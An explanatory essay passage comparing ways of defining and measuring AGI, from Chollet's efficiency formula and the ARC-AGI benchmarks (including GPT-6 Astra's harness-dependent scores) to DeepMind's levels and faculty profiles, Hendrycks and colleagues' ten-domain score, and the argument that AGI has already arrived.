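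- **Scope:** the set of tasks on which one judges the system, each with a weight for how much people value it. For human-like intelligence, tasks that play no part in human life get a weight of zero.
- **Priors (P):** the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn the task, or [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S).
- **Experience (E):** the relevant new information the system receives while learning. At each step this is H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data). Chollet adds up the steps and divides by H(S).
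- **Generalisation difficulty (GD):** the share of the solution that is still missing if one has the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. This is H(S | training solution and initial system) ÷ H(S). It is zero if the test demands nothing beyond the training.

The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ v × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

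where v is the value of the task, θ is the required skill, and the sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to that skill, each with its probability p(C). Roughly, a system scores highly if it turns little information into skill that also works in situations it hasn't met.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard. System A needs 30 practice games and System B needs 30,000, because B absorbs so little from each game that it has to see the same things repeatedly. For both systems, v × θ is 1, P is 0.1, GD is 0.6, and reaching the standard is certain. If A's experience is 0.3, it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. B's experience might come to 1.1, which gives 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. (Experience can exceed 1 because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time.) The two would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure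 A is three times as intelligent on this task. A third system whose programmers had built in the complete solution would score zero however well it played, because its GD would be zero.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no program can find H for every x. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and says that it isn't the one true definition of intelligence. That concession greatly weakens an objection in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. The speaker does accept that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, which is enough for designing tests.

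The objection matters more for AGI claims, because they depend on a definition of AGI. Chollet regards general intelligence as a spectrum, with no point at which a system suddenly has it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop to run his tests, does set a threshold for AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had learned to do most paid work from vast amounts of data could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter and still fall short of this threshold.

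### From still puzzles to games

If a test used words or chess pieces, a system could draw on what it had already learned about them. Chollet therefore restricts his tests to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth. It consists of the understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some pursue goals, along with the basics of number and geometry.

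The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with his paper in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly even as they grew, and did well only once developers trained them to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined more rules per task, so people need about 300 seconds for each. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The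 Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC Prize suspects that some of this skill came from developers training their models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like ARC's. A model can generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until hardly any puzzle in the hidden set is really new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3. Testers gave it grids of plain digits and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

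ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from the easy opening ones. To keep the games distinct, they also checked whether one program could solve two of them with much less code than two separate programs. ARC Prize has made 25 games public and keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its own competition. It made both hidden sets harder than the public one and different in kind.

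The foundation intended the games to test reasoning, so none of them depends on quick reactions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) instead attributes the scores to perception. This is plausible because people see a coloured picture, while models usually receive the grid as text. As counter-evidence, ARC Prize cites a Duke University harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the input format. But the harness also let the model write code to process what it had seen, which may have helped it perceive the grid as well as plan.

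### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 is the first of the three tests to measure experience directly. It counts actions, meaning moves that affect the game, but not the thinking between them. Nearly 500 members of the public played candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, all for the first time, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

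The baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among the people who completed it. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* give a system this score for a level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose five people complete the fourth level of a game, in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 65 actions. The baseline is the third number, 30. A system that takes 60 actions scores (30 ÷ 60)² = 25%, and one that takes 40 scores 56%. A system that takes only 20 would score 225%, but the score for a level is capped at 115%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5, so the fourth level contributes 4/15 of the total, and a score of 25% on it adds just under 7 points to the game score. A system that never finishes the fifth level can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, for the game, however well it plays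 the rest. The final score is the average over all games.

These rules make 100% a higher standard than the average person's score. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline. In the public set, all ten testers finished one game but only 2 of 14 finished another, according to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on that set. On ARC-AGI-2, too, 100% is well above the average. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks.

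In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 accuses the foundation of rigging the metric so that people score highly and anything below human level scores close to nothing. "Close to nothing" is too strong, because a system that needs 20% more actions than the baseline still scores 69%. The complaint about selection is fairer, because "Humans can solve 100%" means only that at least one person could solve each game. Contrasting that headline figure with AI scores below 1% made the gap between a machine and a typical person look larger than it was.

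An action count also captures only part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience within the game but not the priors a model brings from training, which is why it matters so much that the hidden games are new. It also leaves out the cost of thinking. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while the cheapest of Astra's near-perfect runs works out at over $300 per game.

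### Astra's two scores

The table gives the leading verified scores on the semi-private games from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 to the release of Astra.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| by mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
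| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April version of its paper, ARC Prize put Opus 4.6 ahead, with 0.50%. The next two figures come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in which Alberto extended the trend and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year, but they saturated it sooner.

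Part of the rise may again come from training for this kind of task rather than from more efficient learning. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, and The Decoder notes that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one of those games combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. One would expect these results if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games, but they don't prove that it did. Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it.

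Astra's two scores differ because of what the model could remember. ARC Prize at first wanted no harness on its official leaderboard, only a short prompt identical for every model, because a clever harness can contain its designers' own solutions. The Duke harness that did so well on one game scored 0% on another. In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup handicapped its models. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI ran the public games again with the reasoning kept and with "compaction", which replaces old material with a summary, and Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

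Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told critics that a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed, but that general settings open to every customer are fair if testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize therefore published results for Astra from both its notes-only Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which adds the two settings OpenAI had recommended.

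| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at full effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction may explain much of the gain. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) in the Provider Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses.

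TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The objection is right about one comparison that many reports make, including TNW's own, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the official setup, without these memory features. The comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

For a claim that Astra is an AGI, though, the Provider Adapter is the better description of the system. OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, and any developer can switch them on. The settings contain no knowledge of the games. TNW's objection would be sound against a harness written for ARC-AGI-3. It would also be sound if OpenAI claimed AGI for the bare model, because the claim would then rest on its score of 62.7%.

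### Whether the bar moves

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In April, ARC Prize had defined beating the test as matching human efficiency across the private games. Astra matched human efficiency on the semi-private half of those games.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, mainly because its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, while the games are closed and rule-bound. It also believes an AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra only partly did. TNW quoted Knoop's summary that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

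Models took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, at most sixteen months to beat ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months to beat ARC-AGI-3, and each time the ARC Prize Foundation has moved on to something harder. To a critic, this looks like a habit. The usual reply is that passing each version was necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. That position is coherent, but anyone could adopt it after models had passed, so it matters what ARC Prize wrote while they were still failing.

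Most of what ARC Prize wrote supports the reply. In January 2026, before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the coming benchmark as "pointing toward AGI and identifying what remains necessary to achieve it". The April paper on ARC-AGI-3 calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the benchmark as models improve. The foundation's article on human performance, also from April, explained that a score of 100% would mean a system had beaten every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, and made no further claim about the score. ARC Prize now says it also stated clearly at the launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

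Other passages from the same spring imply more. The article on human performance opens with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" and presents the benchmark as the series' first formal measure of learning efficiency. A reader who combined the two would expect a system that matched people on the measure to be an AGI. A few lines later, the article cites the dataset as evidence that no such system exists: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That inference from failure is valid, but the dataset no longer supports the conclusion, so the foundation needs other evidence for it. In the paper, the foundation had also called the limited ability of reasoning models to handle novel domains "a key argument why they fall short of AGI". Astra's result weakens that argument, at least for games.

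Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person. It has since reported that Astra proved this wrong. Its changes to the benchmark since the launch have all favored AI systems, which suggests that it was not trying to keep them below the bar. In April it replaced the second-best human player with the median one as the baseline and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. It later accepted the Provider Adapter.

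The charge does expose a gap in the method. A series of necessary conditions can repeatedly rule out systems as AGI without ever establishing that one qualifies. If what counts is the gap between people and machines, the natural stopping point is when designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In its paper, ARC Prize doesn't say how long that search should last or who should do it.

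For its next test, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Few people produce important innovations, and nobody redesigns their own brain, so a system could fail a test that required either and still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.

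## Matching the human range of abilities as the criterion

A definition of AGI can also be based on a list of human mental abilities. A system qualifies if it does everything on the list about as well as people, however much training it needed. Anyone who writes such a definition has to choose the abilities and the people to compare with, and decide how to treat a system that is excellent at some abilities and very poor at others. Researchers call this uneven pattern "jagged", and it is typical of language models.

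### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates the breadth of a system's abilities from their depth. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. Depth has six levels, most of which correspond to a percentile of human ability.

| Level | Performance | General systems at this level in 2023 |
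|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | none |

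Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are at level 4, but in the narrow column, so they don't count as AGI at any level.

A system only has to match an unskilled person to be rated "Emerging AGI". A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 could write a short essay as well as many skilled adults, but they rated only as Emerging AGI because they were unreliable at mathematics and often made up facts.

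To be rated Competent, a system would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that the system is compared with programmers on programming, and with people who know both languages on translation. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, a system is judged on its potential, whether or not it has been deployed. But Morris and colleagues didn't specify the tasks, so placing any system on their scale is partly a matter of judgement.

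Other DeepMind researchers have since relaxed the standard, perhaps without meaning to. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI", which they explain as median human level on most cognitive tasks. They leave out "skilled", and the median adult can't program or translate Finnish, so a system that does either badly is already above the median. Genewein and colleagues use the term informally and don't try to certify any system with it, but anyone who used their wording for that would date AGI much earlier than under the original.

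### From levels to profiles

In March 2026 DeepMind published the list of abilities that the levels had lacked. Morris and Shane Legg worked on both papers. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which covers text, speech, movement and computer commands;
- attention;
- learning;
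- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and the ability to hold back a response.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

To assess a system, evaluators would give it many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. They would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them, and have a third party check the tasks and the results. They would give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, the percentage of these people the system outperformed.

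Since 2023, the comparison group has changed from skilled adults to a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and evaluators no longer combine the results into one level. A Competent system had to match people on most tasks, but Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. An AGI claim is therefore easier to refute than to establish under this framework. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

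The paper has so far neither certified nor denied that any system is AGI. It profiles only hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for real ones. The largest gaps are in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

In the dispute over harnesses, they want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose the parts. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

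### A score out of 100

Five months earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave two real models numerical scores. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, who made the bet with Miles Brundage. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed it by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember digits well also tend to remember words well, for example, the two tests probably draw on one broader ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle,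 and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory and is one of the 33, has listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out six of them, mostly physical and sensory ones such as smell, touch and motor coordination.

That leaves ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

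| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
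| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after a rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
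| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4's marks fit its "Emerging" label. It had full marks for writing but less than half for mathematics. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding made-up facts. One question testing this ability asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought one.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Any colleague could answer the questions in this domain, such as what address someone mentioned earlier in the day or how the team agreed this week to format the balance sheet. Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither model could store new information long term, and they compare this to amnesia because the user has to explain the context again in every session.

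Developers work around the gap by putting whole books or codebases into the prompt, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long prompts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to work that takes weeks. But the argument is hard to reconcile with their own tests, which check only whether the system remembers. A chatbot that searched its old conversations could name last weekend's film. Burnell and colleagues, who test whole systems regardless of how they work inside, would presumably give it credit, but a grader who agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues that a searchable store is no substitute for real memory might not.

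The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may assess a system by hand with the best tests available. Two careful graders could therefore reach different results, as with the Turing-AGI Test.

The scores in the paper stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they don't show whether Astra meets the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues place the abstract reasoning that the ARC-AGI puzzles test under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points. If Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 earned it the other three and it were otherwise no better than GPT-5, its total would be 60%, only three points above GPT-5's. Astra is better in other ways too, but its total depends heavily on memory, vision and hearing, which ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests.

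### Whether strengths make up for gaps

Consider a system that is perfect in nine domains and has no ability at all in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, is

(9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%

Its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The arithmetic mean treats abilities as interchangeable, so ten points gained in mathematics make up for ten points lost in memory. With the geometric mean, strengths can offset a moderate weakness but never a complete gap. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both as special cases of one formula, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains:

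[ (s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n ]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The result is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the stricter harmonic mean at p = −1. As p approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score, so strengths no longer count. The table applies these four rules to three imaginary systems.

| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest score |
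|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in nine domains, 10% in one | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 60% in all ten | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first system is far more general than the third by the arithmetic mean, but less general by every other rule. The first two rows also show that the geometric mean is unstable near zero, since a slight ability in the tenth domain raises the score from 0% to 79%.

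Fourati recalculated the published scores, using a total of 58% for GPT-5. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean 0%, but he got 16% because he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%, so the 16% is largely an artefact of that choice. The same choice affects the summary measure he recommends, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

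He argues that 24% is the more realistic figure because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things. Claude Opus 5's much higher score on ARC-AGI-2, for example, is no evidence of whether it can remember last weekend's film.

His main point, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that people's abilities rely on one another, as reasoning relies on working memory, so a severe gap in one can hold back the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system with a score of 90% but no memory storage would be severely impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, but oddly they chose a total that conceals such gaps.

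Ordinary averages can also hide gaps inside a domain. GPT-5 got 6 of 10 points for auditory processing, all of them for transcribing speech and the quality of its voice. It got none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule that prevents this too. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family.

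But a rule can be too strict for people. Someone born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then absurdly put their general intelligence at zero. Even memory is a less clear case than it seems. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new long-term memories and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. It seems wrong to say either that he lacked general intelligence or that he could do whatever a well-educated adult can. A definition of AGI therefore has to specify which of the two it requires. If the claim is that a system can take over the full range of human mental work, one large gap should be enough to reject the claim, and the arithmetic mean is the wrong rule.

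### A common factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists don't usually define general intelligence as a long list of abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, *g*, explains this pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for such a factor in AI models.

He collected scores for 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones, so he found scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA). He used principal component analysis, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues applied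 to interest rates, to find the weighted sum of the five scores that best captures the differences between models.

This one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. In people, the corresponding figure is usually 40% to 60%.

Part of the result is trivial, because newer models are better at nearly everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated how each benchmark's scores rise with release date and analysed only how far each model scored above or below that trend. The common factor still explained 77%, so a model that does unusually well for its release date on one of these benchmarks tends to do so on the others.

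The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing periods. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks developers had begun to specialise, for instance in programming or step-by-step reasoning. The drop may also have occurred because the average score had risen from 59% to 80%. When models come close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and owe more to chance, which weakens correlations. With so few models, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. After September 2024 the common factor seems to weaken further, and a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall seems to appear. That finding rests on four models, and he could not confirm it statistically.

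Krakauer also infers that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, because 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative after he removed the common factor. Removing the factor produces most of this effect by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so once it is gone, each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one must be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts, the average correlation will be about −0.25 for any set of models, and Krakauer found −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative, since MATH still correlates positively with GPQA, and GSM8K with HumanEval.

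A strong common factor doesn't support an AGI claim, even if, as Krakauer says, it means that models have general intelligence in strictly psychometric terms. The factor describes how a group of models differ from one another, so a group of very weak models could have an equally strong one. It also can't reveal an ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, and if every model did, memory would have no effect on the analysis because the scores would not vary. Models can therefore be jagged by human standards and still show a stronger common factor than people do. A good score on one text benchmark is a reason to expect good scores on similar ones, but it doesn't indicate that a model can learn on the job.

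### Whether people are the right yardstick

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. Any claim that AI has already met the human standard depends heavily on these details.

One objection is that no human meets this standard. The median lawyer, programmer and translator from Finnish are different people, so a system that matched skilled adults at most cognitive tasks would know more than any human. On this view, a definition of general intelligence that excludes every human is flawed.

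Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition covers abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the combined expertise of all such people. That is true of each task, but a score of 100% requires all the tasks. A historian who has forgotten calculus loses two points, and she loses another if she can't keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a full score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, which is more than most people mean by "well-educated".

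DeepMind's new framework reduces the problem by using a sample of ordinary adults, but doesn't remove it. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the people in the sample, but it may match different people in each faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair (and normally distributed scores) it would be one in eleven. At least evaluators using the framework could see how exclusive this standard is, because they test people on the same tasks and can count how many meet it.

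The opposite objection is that the human range is too narrow. Krakauer prefers to speak of dimensions of intelligence, so that people, animals and machines can each be strong in different ones. Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and they note that AI systems can already do things people can't, such as generate images directly or perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The experts also disagree about what the human range is. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of ten domains, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Metacognition is a faculty in Burnell and colleagues' DeepMind framework but has no domain of its own in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

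There is a yardstick that doesn't mention people at all. Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among Genewein's co-authors, proposed in 2007 to define an agent's intelligence as its performance across every task that a computer could generate:

intelligence = sum over all computable tasks of [ 2^(−H) × expected reward ]

H is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Chollet's formula also uses the length of a shortest program. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to think about systems far beyond the human level. It can't replace a human comparison in practice, because nobody can calculate it and it has no threshold score for AGI. They therefore still define AGI by the median person. They note that education and technology raise this standard by making people more capable, so they fix it at what individuals can do today.

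Defenders of the human yardstick can also say that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and that most of the work anyone wants from an AGI is work people now do. The second reason is better, but it justifies an item on the list only if a system that lacks the ability does worse at such work. Burnell and colleagues say there are good theoretical grounds to expect this for all ten of their faculties, but that researchers still have to show it. For long-term memory, someone could give a weeks-long project to two versions of a system, one that learns from its experience and one that only searches its notes. If the second did as well, the zero in GPT-5's profile would describe a difference from people but would be a poor reason to deny that such a system is an AGI.

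## The argument that AGI has already been reached, and the replies

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at American universities. They argue that gaps in ability shouldn't disqualify an AI system from being generally intelligent, just as forgetting her calculus doesn't disqualify a historian. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they give a definition, evidence and an argument that connects the two, so a critic can say which step fails.

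### From human standards to a verdict

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they assume that humans qualify. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them conceding that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it even though it calculates better than any person.

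They then remove four demands that people often make of machines:

- perfection, because people make mistakes and are still intelligent;
- universality, because nobody can do every mental task, and a great physicist may speak only one language;
- human likeness, because an intelligent alien might think in a completely different way;
- superintelligence, because no person outdoes the experts in every field.

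Chen and colleagues group their evidence into three levels, which they call a cascade. At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an ordinary conversation and pass school exams. At the expert level, it can win medals at mathematical olympiads, solve doctoral-level problems in several fields and write complex code. At the superhuman level, it would make revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperform the best experts. They hold that language models have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because almost no person would reach it.

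The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. The standard for machines should be no higher than the one people apply to each other.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, so behaviour is the right evidence for machines too.
4. The best language models perform better than many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent.
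5. Therefore these models are generally intelligent.

The definition requires almost all cognitive tasks, but the cascade of evidence covers only a sample of impressive ones. A sample may be enough to judge a person, as in the bar exam, but not a model. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Another difficulty is that, without a bright line, the verdict is clear only for systems far from the boundary, like the person and the calculator. A system that is better at mathematics than nearly everyone but can't store a new memory may well be close to it. Chen and colleagues could still be right to call such a system generally intelligent, but "the evidence is clear" would be too strong.

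### Two earlier versions

Sébastien Bubeck, Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, made a more hesitant case in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023. They gave an early version of GPT-4 tasks it was unlikely to have seen in training, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI.

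Bubeck and colleagues called their own approach subjective and informal, and they had specific reasons for describing GPT-4 as "incomplete." Their definition of intelligence, taken from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, includes learning quickly and from experience, and they acknowledged that GPT-4 could not learn continually. It also made things up and planned badly. Asked how many prime numbers lie between 150 and 250, it gave the wrong number, but when they told it to list the primes before counting them, it correctly found 18. The critics mostly accepted these observations. Aguilera Briones, whose framework for judging definitions of AGI comes up below, notes that the dispute was about whether what GPT-4 did counted as general intelligence.

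Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in October 2023 that the chatbots of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Their essay in the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, cited the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input these systems could handle, and users' ability to teach them a new task within a prompt. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

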